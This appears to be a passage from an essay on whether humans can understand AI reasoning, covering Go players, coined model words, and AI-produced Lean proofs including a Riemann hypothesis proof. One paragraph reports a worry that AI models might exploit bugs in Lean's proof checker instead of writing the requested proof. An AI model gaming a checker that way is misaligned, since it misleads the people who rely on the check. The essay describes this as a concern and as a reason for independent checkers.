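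This explanation is weaker than the title implies. Each game has only one new move, and the study covered only the first 60 moves of each game, so the new moves themselves account for only about 3% of the improvement. They were also still worse than other moves on average, by about 0.1 points, down from 0.6 before. Exploring may have helped indirectly, but players might equally have learned better moves that happened to be new.

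*Computers and chess masters* provides better evidence that the programs caused the overall improvement. It reports that Korean players in the army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. It also reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

### Did they understand the moves or memorize them?

Shin and colleagues argue that memorization can't be the whole explanation:

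- About 40% of the players' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% got better too.
- Quality rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had left every recorded sequence by move 21.
- Players also improved at answering an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice.

These results rule out the simplest form of memorization, in which players recite a whole opening. Players could still be using memorized corner patterns, which can recur even when the whole-board position is new. A memorized move also doesn't have to be the one KataGo ranks first, since programs often rate several moves almost equally.

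A match in July 2026 shows how useful such patterns can be. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He lost the first game and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points. In Lantz (2026), *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse explains that in the second game Shin steered into a very long, complicated corner sequence, which he played perfectly because he had memorized KataGo's answers beforehand. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, adds that the sequence was meant to shrink the space in which KataGo could catch up. So Shin also understood when the memorized moves would be useful.

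The match is weak evidence of how close humans have come to programs, because KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during its opponent's turn, while the champion had five hours per game.

*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a critique of the 2023 study, argues that all the improvement comes before move 60, while players can still imitate memorized openings. Professional games often last more than 200 moves. According to the critique, players who had understood the programs' ideas should also play better after the memorized moves end. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) analyzed 749,190 moves in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* and also found the largest gains early in the game.

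But the lack of improvement late in the game has another possible explanation. Morse thinks the champion calculated at least as well as KataGo in their match, and that KataGo's advantage was in judging who is ahead. If he is right, professionals had the most to learn in the opening, where there is too much to calculate and judgement matters most.

Some evidence reaches past move 60. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fates of different groups of stones depend on each other, using the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026. Since 2016, players have left more of the board unsettled at once, which is closer to how the programs play. Among human players the measure falls as skill rises, so better play alone doesn't explain the change.

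That looks like a change in style rather than memorized moves, but a memorized opening could also lead to a more complicated middle game. The rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee, so superhuman programs can't explain all of it. Players' error rates still climb as fights accumulate, so their willingness to accept complicated positions doesn't show that they have mastered them.

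Go professionals clearly pass the using test. Unlike a human-engine team, they play without the program's help, so they retain whatever they gained from it. They also choose the program's move more often than they used to, which is modest evidence that they can predict its moves.

It is harder to show that people can check or explain the programs' moves themselves. Someone with a program can play out a doubtful move and see what happens, but still relies on the program to evaluate the result. MIT Technology Review, as quoted in a forum post by towforce (2026), reported that even top players don't understand all of the programs' moves. One player said the moves seem to come from "a higher dimension" and described learning from them as acquiring a gut feeling.

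Less skilled players may overestimate what they have learned. In the essay *how go players disempower themselves to ai*, a Go teacher estimates that about half the students at an online school had secretly used an AI program in at least one practice game. In interviews, they said they had stayed in control and were still thinking for themselves. The teacher thinks they agreed with the program's moves without absorbing anything. A reader of the essay added that recognizing a good move is much easier than finding one, just as following a proof is easier than writing it. These are one teacher's impressions of students who broke the rules, so they don't show what careful study with a program can do.

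To test directly whether Go players understand familiar corner patterns or have only memorized them, researchers could move one distant stone so that the memorized answer becomes a mistake. Players who understand the pattern should notice that the answer no longer works and be able to say why.

### New words for people and models

Neither the grandmasters nor the Go players got a name for what they learned. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining words that people and language models share. Some of these words would teach human concepts to models, and others would let people refer to concepts that only models have. A good word is general enough to reuse but specific enough to convey something precise.

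A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers. To coin a word, researchers add a new list and adjust its numbers until prompts containing the word produce the kind of answer they want, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues trained one word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that makes the answers more varied.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) took the idea further by asking the model what its new words meant. One word made the model give wrong answers. The numbers representing it started as a copy of those for "single", an unrelated word, yet the model correctly described it as producing incorrect answers. This suggests that training had given the word a meaning that the model could partly put into ordinary language. Some questions didn't produce useful descriptions, so the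 researchers had another model, Gemini, summarize the replies to a full questionnaire.

The new words could also be combined. When the researchers wanted answers with up to three properties at once, using the words succeeded more often than giving the model a few examples in the prompt. The advantage was clearest for the most complex property.

Someone who has such a word can use it to steer the model, and can check the model's description by predicting what the word will do and then trying it. The word doesn't explain why the model groups certain answers together, because it is only a list of numbers.

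In these tests, people chose concepts they already understood, such as short answers or wrong ones. The results are good evidence that a new word can teach a model a human concept, but they provide little evidence about whether a new word can teach people a concept the model learned. To test that, researchers could train a word on examples of a feature that nobody has managed to label. They could then check whether people who read the model's description of the word predict new cases better than people who see only the examples.

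## Case reports of people reading AI-produced proofs

In autumn 2026, AI systems proved several major theorems before anyone could explain why they were true, and mathematicians then set out to read the proofs. Accounts of these efforts come closer to showing whether people can follow machine reasoning than any experiment with puzzles or chess positions. But they are case reports. There are only a few cases, the oldest is about two months old, and nobody assigned readers to different aids or measured what they understood.

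### What a Lean check establishes

Several of these proofs exist in Lean, the language that the AI company Axiom used to check the classification of finite simple groups by computer. This small example proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b m n : ℕ)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first three lines state the theorem that if a is twice m and b is twice n, then a + b is twice m + n. The last line proves it by replacing a with 2m and b with 2n, then multiplying out the bracket, which makes the two sides identical.

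Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that Lean's developers recommend also running proofs through independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share the kernel's bugs. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner has not seen this happen except when someone asked for it. His own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

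Even a perfect kernel checks only the statement in the code. Someone who defined "even" so that every whole number counted could prove that 7 is even, and the kernel would accept it. In November 2026, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London posted four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes:

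- Does the formal statement match the one mathematicians have in mind?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

A Lean check also doesn't cover any explanation written alongside the code. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September result on fluid flow does not match the written proof. The theorem is still true, but readers of the written proof can't rely on the Lean check to have caught mistakes in it.

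### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

extended to complex numbers. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every s at which the function is zero should have real part ½. These zeros control how far the number of primes up to x can stray from the usual estimate. Under the hypothesis, the gap grows only slightly faster than √x. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the square root of a trillion is only a million.

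The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only that the real parts of the zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1, so the gap can grow faster than √x but still more slowly than x.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by one of its models, which had found most of the results from a single prompt. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis stood out among the 377 announced results. By 19 October, number theorists had worked through it. The proof connected old concepts in ways nobody had noticed, though they had expected it to need new ones. Alexander Dunn, one of the readers, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

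These readers did well on at least two of the four tests of understanding, since they could explain where the proof's ideas came from and what the proof was good for. Maksym Radziwiłł said that the vast majority of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version.

They also had unusual advantages, since the proof relied partly on techniques that Dunn and Radziwiłł had pioneered and they had a written manuscript to read. Thirteen days is therefore probably close to the best case for a major theorem. Most AI-written proofs also don't attract readers, but this one did because the result was so important. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) notes that a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős already has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for.

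### A faster algorithm and two rounds of simplification

In another case from October, people both read a machine's proof and improved it. Textbook methods take about n² steps to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero (the 3SUM problem), and about n³ to find the shortest route between every pair of n places. Decades of work had barely improved on either, and many computer scientists assumed that nobody could lower the exponents.

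*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the running-time exponents for the two problems from 2 and 3 to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm. The two researchers then worked to understand, simplify and strengthen it, and Claude checked the main results in Lean. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM exponent saves only about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers. The result matters mainly because it shows that the supposed limit can be beaten, and how.

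The algorithm multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers) when only some entries of the result are needed. Computing each of these entries separately repeats a lot of work, while multiplying the full matrices computes entries that aren't needed. The algorithm computes intermediate products that many of the needed entries share. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried similar approaches without success, so they were well placed to see why this one worked. They could also identify which well-known problems it speeds up and two that it doesn't, which is good evidence that they can use it to make predictions.

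On 14 October, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, published an easier argument with smaller savings. It rests on one line of algebra. Suppose that the wanted entry is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂, and let p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂. Then for any values of x and y, adding over j = 1, 2 and 3,

Σ [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂

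Multiplying out the square bracket leaves (x₁ + x₂)yⱼ + x₁qⱼ + pⱼqⱼ. The subtracted product cancels the (x₁ + x₂)yⱼ terms. The x₁qⱼ terms sum to zero because the three q's do, so the remaining pⱼqⱼ terms are the answer.

This replaces two multiplications with seven, but x and y can take any values, and Karingula and Lovett choose them so that many entries share the six products inside the brackets. With their settings, about seven shared products are enough for every 100 entries. The subtracted product belongs to a single entry, so the algorithm can skip it if that entry isn't needed. Repeating the step on smaller and smaller blocks gives the faster method.

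Anyone who remembers school algebra can check that line and see why it works, so the central step passes both the checking and the explaining tests. Karingula and Lovett used many AI agents to look for simplifications, which they judged and refined themselves. They also gave up some speed to make the argument simpler, much as models trained to write checkable solutions lose some accuracy.

### Seventeen million lines

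On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found over months of work with Claude. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions that describe primes with a given remainder, such as those that leave 1 when divided by 4. He published the proof only in Lean, with no readable paper. It has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*), which is probably more Lean code than people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

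The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it, answering all four of Buzzard's questions:

- The statement was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
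- Lean's kernel and several other checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Someone could also cheat by adding the hypothesis as an assumption. Rubinstein ruled this out by confirming that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker took under 28 minutes to check the whole exported proof.

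*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, points out that a person needs to look at only two of the files to see what Alpöge proved. One defines the statements that Mathlib doesn't already have, and the other proves them all by citing results from the remaining 175,185 files. People can read the statements while computers check the proof, which is an effective division of labour for the checking test.

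People can also use the theorem without understanding the proof. In 1976, Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to work if the generalized Riemann hypothesis was true. A programmer can now rely on the test without reading the Lean proof.

### Aids for reading the proof

Within days, people had built several aids to help explain why the theorem holds. Naskręcki (2026), in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, provides an illustrated atlas that divides the argument into 14 components. A graph shows which depend on which, and links lead to the Lean code. The atlas summarizes the strategy in three steps:

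1. Find an upper limit for certain sums over prime numbers. The limit has to hold at every point in a range from Y to Y^(3/2), and there have to be such ranges for arbitrarily large Y.
2. Show that a zero with real part above ½ would contradict this limit.
3. Use a known symmetry, which pairs any zero on one side of ½ with one on the other side, to rule out zeros below ½ as well.

This is a good start on the explaining test because it shows how the pieces fit together. However, nearly all the difficulty is in finding the limit, and the atlas mainly names the tools used for that step, such as Galois representations. It maps 107 definitions and theorems in the code, while Rubinstein counts almost 1.5 million on which the final results depend, including basic library facts. Like a pruned attribution graph, the atlas leaves out so much that a reader could easily mistake the outline for the full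 argument.

Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, wrote a guide with three AI systems to try to explain the proof in the style of classical number theory. The guide covers only the original Riemann hypothesis. It grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. It deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates. It proves the estimates using published theorems, but it reduces the inequality to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright.

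The guide helps readers both check the proof and understand it, since a number theorist can follow the steps from the thirteen hypotheses to the theorem. It also works through the simplest case in full. But Lean doesn't check the guide's prose, so readers also have to check the 101 new pages produced in a day.

A more direct approach is to shorten the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a rewritten version in two editions, both of which prove the same theorems as the original. The last column is based on someone reading one line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year.

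| Version | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | About 24 years |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | About 5 months |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | About 5 weeks |

These times are only illustrative, and they make the compact edition look better than it is. The readable edition is four times as long because its writers were trying to make it easier to follow. Shortening the proof makes the steps more practical for a person to check and leaves much less to search through for anyone trying to explain it. But it only reduces the length by a constant factor, so if the next proof were 57 times as long as this one was before shortening, the same saving would leave readers with 17 million lines again.

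In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Zador mapped the fields of mathematics that the proof draws on. With Claude's help, Zador sorted the files of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof was the broadest. Its steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps joined different fields. The comparison included three theorems that people had proved, one of them Fermat's Last Theorem.

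This map doesn't directly serve any of the four tests, although it could help readers decide which experts to ask. The sorting was automatic and relied on the names of files and results, which can be unreliable. In *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, which uses a different method, the predicted field agreed with a language model's reading only about half the time. Alpöge's code also uses no outside library except Mathlib, so it has to prove a lot of background mathematics itself. This might make it look broader than a proof whose background was already in Mathlib.

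Zador also suggests why the proof feels so unsatisfying. He thinks people feel they understand something when they can compress it into a theory small enough to run in their heads. Even at 76,000 lines, the proof is far too long for that. The three-step summary is short enough, but it leaves out how to find the limit. Feeling that one understands can also be misleading. People felt most confident about the neural network whose features they located least accurately.

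### How far readers had come by early December

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) surveys the work up to 30 November. By then, Rubinstein had added a 45-page outline of the shortened proof, and Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that marks exactly which steps are still taken on trust. In ten days, people had gone from having nothing readable to having several partial explanations.

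Readers still had no complete explanation of the theorem. Soon after the proof appeared, Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The proof's strategy was clearer by the end of the month, but a reader who takes the hardest estimate on trust still can't fully explain the theorem.

Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, speak about the proof. This shows that experts were working on it together, but the turnout doesn't show how much the audience understood.

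Within ten days of the release, Axiom extended the method to a version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, though its result depends on three published theorems that it has not checked in Lean. Such an extension is normally strong evidence that someone understood the method, but it is weaker evidence here because Axiom's AI agents might have produced it without any person being able to explain the method.

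Nobody seems to have tested whether readers can use the proof to make predictions. One test would be to ask number theorists which related functions the method will work for and where it will fail, before an AI system tries them. People who had only memorized the outline would probably do little better than chance.

On the day of the release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. The best digested was a readable proof that an idealized fluid can develop infinite speeds or other singular behaviour in finite time. The second was a similar result for a more realistic fluid, which had a clear strategy but a paper that still needed work. The Riemann proof came last. Tao expected it to take time to digest, but thought readers would benefit from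 being able to ask its human author questions.

### Does a proof have to make sense to people?

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish logical proofs, which a machine can check without understanding them, from intelligible proofs, which give mathematicians ideas they can grasp, share and build on. They accept that Lean secures certainty, but hold that a genuine proof must be both logical and intelligible. By that standard, 17 million lines that nobody can explain are not a genuine proof.

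De Toffoli and Duede also argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof is special because anyone can in principle go through it and see that the theorem is true, without taking another person's word for it. Someone who can't follow the Lean code has to trust the software instead.

This argument is less convincing for very long proofs, because mathematicians already trust work they have not read, such as the classification of finite simple groups. Anyone with enough computing power can also rerun the checks. The argument about understanding is stronger, because a person can run every checker successfully and still have no idea why the zeros lie where they do.

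The main reply is that a checked theorem is already knowledge, and the explanation can come later. The Lean and Mathlib communities took roughly this position when they certified the proof and looked forward to work explaining its new ideas. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand, but thought distilling its ideas would take years.

The October cases support this reply, since people explained the machine's results soon after it produced them. However, the readers in both cases knew the techniques well, and the quasi-Riemann proof came with a manuscript. Neither case shows that a proof drawing on as many specialized fields as Alpöge's will become equally clear.

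A human-written proof attempt released the same day shows why readability alone is not enough. Alessandro Masullo's 940-page attempt at the generalized Riemann hypothesis was meant for people to read, and one expert had been reading it for months. Readers could follow much of the text, but it did not prove the hypothesis. Within about eight hours of its release, readers using AI models had reported problems. McBurnett says that about ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

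Tao takes a position between these two. In his lecture, he calls a proof that nobody can properly explain incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. He divides the work of solving a problem into five stages:

1. Generate a proof.
2. Verify it.
3. Write it up clearly.
4. Have other mathematicians digest and accept it.
5. Work it into the standard theory, with the right proof in place of the first one.

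Tao calls the last stage the slowest and most valuable. He expects AI to produce proofs faster than people can get them through the later stages, a problem he calls "proof indigestion". He wants mathematicians to value explaining and reviewing proofs more than being first. The later stages went quickly in the 3SUM work, where people had replaced the first proof with a simpler one by mid-October.

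His rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. The rule makes sense for journals, but if it also covered posting files online, it would have kept Alpöge's proof from the people who shortened it in five days and wrote guides to it.

AI can help write up proofs, but Tao thinks the text can become too smooth. When a human author finds a step difficult, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark often shows the reader where to slow down. An AI-written version may make hard and easy steps look alike, so it is hard to learn from even though it reads easily. This concern plausibly applies to the new guides to the Riemann proof, although nobody has compared what people learn from AI-written and human-written versions of the same argument.

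Someone also has to want to do this work. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" similar to what mathematicians have traditionally received for new proofs. Without such credit, readers may keep focusing on the most famous theorems and leave many of the other October results unexplained.

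## Arguments over whether cognitive tools can keep pace with machines

A simple model shows how long a new aid can hold off growing amounts of machine-written work. Suppose that the material people need to understand grows g-fold a year, and that an aid divides the effort of reading it by k. After t years, the effort is gᵗ/k times what it was before the aid arrived. It is back where it started when gᵗ = k, which happens after

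t = ln k / ln g

years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Two of the larger benefits measured in experiments can serve as values of k: the sixfold advantage Cheng found for diagrams on the pulley problem, and the 16-fold difference in time between the hardest and easiest versions of the Tower of Hanoi. For g, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) estimates how fast the capacity to run AI agents is growing. Raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the same year. The table shows how many years of growth each aid would offset.

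| Yearly growth in material | Sixfold aid | Sixteenfold aid |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 2.6-fold | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 4.6-fold | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The delay depends on the logarithm of k, so it grows more slowly than the aids improve. Combining two sixfold aids into a 36-fold one only doubles the delay, from 1.2 years to 2.3.

### Why capacity is a poor proxy

The 4.6 figure measures hardware. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) explains that the index behind it compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as speed. Running twice as many agents in a data centre doesn't make any argument twice as long. If a thousand agents try the same problem and one succeeds, there is still only one proof to read. People also don't need to understand most of what agents produce, such as routine code. However, a better model might write proofs that are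 harder to follow page for page, and a measure of capacity wouldn't show that either.

More direct measures are also flawed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 4% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in April 2026 and 25% in August. At that rate, the share would grow about 240-fold in a year, which is impossible because it can't exceed 100%. The increase may also partly reflect authors becoming more willing to admit using AI. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of g for material that people need to understand, so the delays in the table are only illustrations.

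The model also assumes that the aid never improves. If aids improve h-fold every year, the delay becomes ln k / ln(g/h). With g = 4.6 and h = 2, the sixfold aid gives a delay of 2.2 years and the sixteenfold aid 3.3 years. If h is at least as large as g, people never fall behind.

Cognitive tools help much more if they slow the rate at which reading effort grows with length. Suppose an aid let people read n lines with the effort that √n lines take now. A million-line argument would then take as much effort as a thousand lines do now. If lengths grew 4.6-fold a year, the effort would take about nine years to reach what a million lines require now. If the effort instead grew with the logarithm of the length, each year would add the same small amount of work.

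### How definitions shorten proofs

Definitions can produce this kind of logarithmic compression. Let S₁ stand for xx, S₂ for S₁S₁, S₃ for S₂S₂ and so on. Twenty such definitions fit on a few lines, but S₂₀ written out in full has 1,048,576 symbols, and S₃₀ has more than a billion. Place-value notation is similarly compact, needing only seven digits for a million. Some truths have no short explanation, so not everything can be shortened like this.

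Lemmas, which are results proved once and then reused, can shorten proofs the way definitions shorten strings. Suppose domino 0 in a numbered row falls, and every falling domino knocks over the next. Proving one step at a time that domino 1,048,576 falls takes over a million steps. A first lemma could establish that whenever a domino falls, so does the one two places further on. Using that lemma twice proves a second lemma about four places. If each new lemma doubles the distance in this way, the twentieth covers all 1,048,576 places.

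More abstract lemmas reach much further. Call a number n *good* if, whenever any domino falls, the one 2ⁿ places further on falls too. Zero is good, because 2⁰ = 1 and each domino knocks over the next. If n is good, so is n + 1, because two jumps of 2ⁿ make one jump of 2ⁿ⁺¹. Goodness therefore passes from each number to the next, exactly as falling does, and the same trick works again. Call n *very good* if, whenever any number is good, the number 2ⁿ further on is good too. Each new level needs only the same short argument:

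| Levels of definition | Domino that the proof reaches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 65,536 |
| 6 | A number with 19,729 digits |

With five levels, for example, 0 has the top property, so 1 has the next one down, 2 the next, and 4 the next, which is being very good. Then 16 is good, so domino 2¹⁶ falls.

In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen showed that people can always remove the lemmas from a proof in first-order logic, which deals with individual objects but not collections of them. In 1979, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found families of theorems that have short proofs with lemmas, but whose shortest proofs without lemmas grow as fast as the numbers in the right-hand column of the table.

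George Boolos gave an even more extreme example in "A Curious Inference" (1987). It uses a function f that starts with doubling, so f(1, x) = 2x. Repeated doubling gives f(2, x) = 2ˣ, and repeating that operation makes f(3, x) a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. Boolos's conclusion amounts to saying that if domino 1 falls and each domino knocks over the next, then domino f(5, 5) falls.

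Anyone can see that this is true, but a proof in basic logic, even with lemmas, would need at least as many symbols as the value of a tower of 65,536 twos, far more than could fit in the universe. In second-order logic, which also allows statements about collections of numbers, the proof takes about a page. It defines the collection of all numbers reachable from 1 by repeatedly adding 1, and shows that applying f to numbers in this collection always gives another number in it.

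Kurt Gödel had announced a general result of this kind in 1936. His speed-up theorem says that moving to a stronger system can shorten some proofs by more than any computable rate. One example is the sentence "this sentence has no proof in system S with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If S had such a proof, the sentence would be false, and S could show that by exhibiting the proof, so S would contradict itself. The sentence is therefore true if S is consistent. S can prove it by ruling out every shorter proof, which takes at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. A system that adds the assumption that S is consistent can prove it in a few pages, which saves the reader an enormous amount of work but requires accepting one more assumption.

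### From short proofs to understood ones

Boolos's domino example gives the strongest reason to hope that people can keep up with machines. A person who understands the idea can explain why the conclusion holds and predict that any other domino in the row will fall, without working through any of the steps. But logicians designed theorems like this one to have an enormous gap between the idea and the steps, and nobody knows how often machine-proved theorems have a similar gap.

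Someone also has to find the definitions, and the speed-up theorems give no method for doing so. In 2022, Christoph Benzmüller and colleagues gave Boolos's problem to automatic theorem provers. The programs found short proofs and the lemmas for them, but only after people had supplied suitable definitions.

The mathematician David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), says finding definitions was the hard part of his own best work too. Once he had the right framework, he knew that one of his main theorems was true and that proving it would be straightforward. He also quotes Peter Scholze, who had an idea for a new kind of geometric object, the diamond. Scholze needed several months or more to find a good name, then another two or three years to settle on the right definition.

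Readers then have to learn the definitions. If each of twenty definitions took an hour, a reader could master a million-symbol expression in 20 hours. But if each took twice as long as the one before, the total would be over a million hours and the saving would disappear. The saving therefore depends on how quickly definitions get harder as they build on each other. Mathematics students learn long chains of them, which suggests that the difficulty doesn't usually double each time, but it takes them years.

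Even a short proof can be hard to understand. *Even more on AI and math*, a computer scientist's blog post, describes how a colleague got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to solve a problem the blogger had posed in 2015. The proof was just over seven pages long and looked well written. But the blogger, an expert in the area, struggled to see the intuition behind it or keep all the new notation in mind, and decided it would be easier to prove the result from scratch. The resulting proof took two pages and established something slightly stronger.

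This is one case, and as the author points out, people find their own proofs easier to remember. Knowing the answer in advance also helped. Still, the new notation was part of what made the machine's proof hard to read, so definitions don't automatically help readers.

### Tools that build better tools

Douglas Engelbart's answer was to make h large. In a 1962 report, he proposed using computers to help people solve problems interactively, not only to calculate. He wanted the first users to be the people who built such tools, so that each improvement would help them make the next, a process he called bootstrapping. If every improvement sped up the search for further ones by the same proportion, aids would improve exponentially, and people could keep pace as long as h stayed above g.

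Parts of this worked very well. Engelbart's group demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and shared editing in 1968, and billions of people now use all three. It is much harder to argue that human understanding has since improved by a steady factor every year. Faster editing helps someone write down a definition but does little to shorten the months of thought that Scholze needed. The loop is also at least as useful to machines, because AI systems can help build their own successors.

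Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, suggest that AI could supply the new ideas the loop needs. They contrast handing a problem over to a computer with using a computer to change how people think. Their main example is a font design tool. Its neural network, trained on more than 50,000 fonts, draws a 4,096-pixel letter from 40 numbers. To make a font bolder, the tool takes the average numbers for a set of bold fonts, subtracts the average for a set of ordinary ones, and adds some of the difference to the numbers for the user's font.

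A beginner might make letters bold by thickening every line, which would soon fill the hole in a capital A. The network learned from its examples that designers keep the hole open, so the tool lowers the crossbar. A user who notices this learns a principle of type design from the tool. But the tool doesn't make the principle explicit, and Carter and Nielsen admit it would be better if the model could identify what it had learned and show it. They also warn that such tools can teach mistakes. In some models of faces, adding a smile also makes the face look more feminine, because women smiled more often than men in the training photos.

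Carter and Nielsen hope that new ways of thinking could one day speed up AI development, which would lead to more new ways of thinking. They call this loop "extremely speculative", and it still is. Nine years later, the attempt to teach AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters is one of the few direct tests of whether people can learn a machine's concepts, and it took a lot of work to teach a handful of ideas. Carter and Nielsen also accept that machines might eventually beat people at most or all cognitive tasks. They think improving human thought would be worthwhile even then, just as learning chess is. This is a good reason to build such tools even if they don't let people keep pace with machines.

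### Is anything beyond human understanding?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be explained. A universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks people are universal in a similar way when it comes to explanations. On his view, an AI could be faster than a person or remember more, but technology can make up for both, so no machine could have an idea that people could never understand.

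Deutsch may well be right, but people are short of speed and memory. Reading the original Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take one person about 24 years, which is possible in principle but enormously difficult in practice. The comparison with computers is also weaker than it seems. Someone with enough paper could carry out every step of a program by hand without knowing why it works, and would pass the checking test at best. Deutsch would rightly say that an explanation is more than a list of steps, but then being able to follow any list of steps doesn't show that people can grasp any explanation.

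Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is optimistic for a different reason. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that he imagines a library in which superintelligent AIs have written down every possible proof, so nobody could add a new one. Litt thinks mathematicians would be delighted and would get straight to work, because their job is already to understand things.

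This is a convincing argument that mathematicians would still have plenty to do, but it doesn't show that they could keep up. In the library, keeping up would be as hard as possible, since nearly every book would stay unread. Mathematicians would depend heavily on someone or something to tell them which shelves to visit.

When companies and amateurs tried their AI models on ten research problems in math in early 2026, Litt says, the models solved perhaps eight but also produced thousands of pages of wrong answers. Computer-checked proofs in Lean have since removed much of the need to look for mistakes.

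### Too few readers and too little credit

Mathematicians have never kept up with each other's work, let alone that of machines. Bessis estimates that a professional reads a few hundred articles in a career, less than 0.1% of the millions in the literature. They manage because other people read the rest, find what matters and rewrite it in a usable form.

Machines could produce more work than people can follow, even with cognitive tools. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models. Those agents could easily work more hours than all the knowledge workers in the United States. Even if those workers did nothing but read, they would have less than an hour for each hour of agent work. Most of that work wouldn't need reading, but people would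 still have to decide which parts did.

The expert who rewrote the seven-page proof concludes that keeping up would take more mathematicians, but thinks academia is unlikely to grow quickly. *Even more on AI and math* also suggests training AI to write proofs that are easier for people to follow. This looks more promising because it would save time for every reader.

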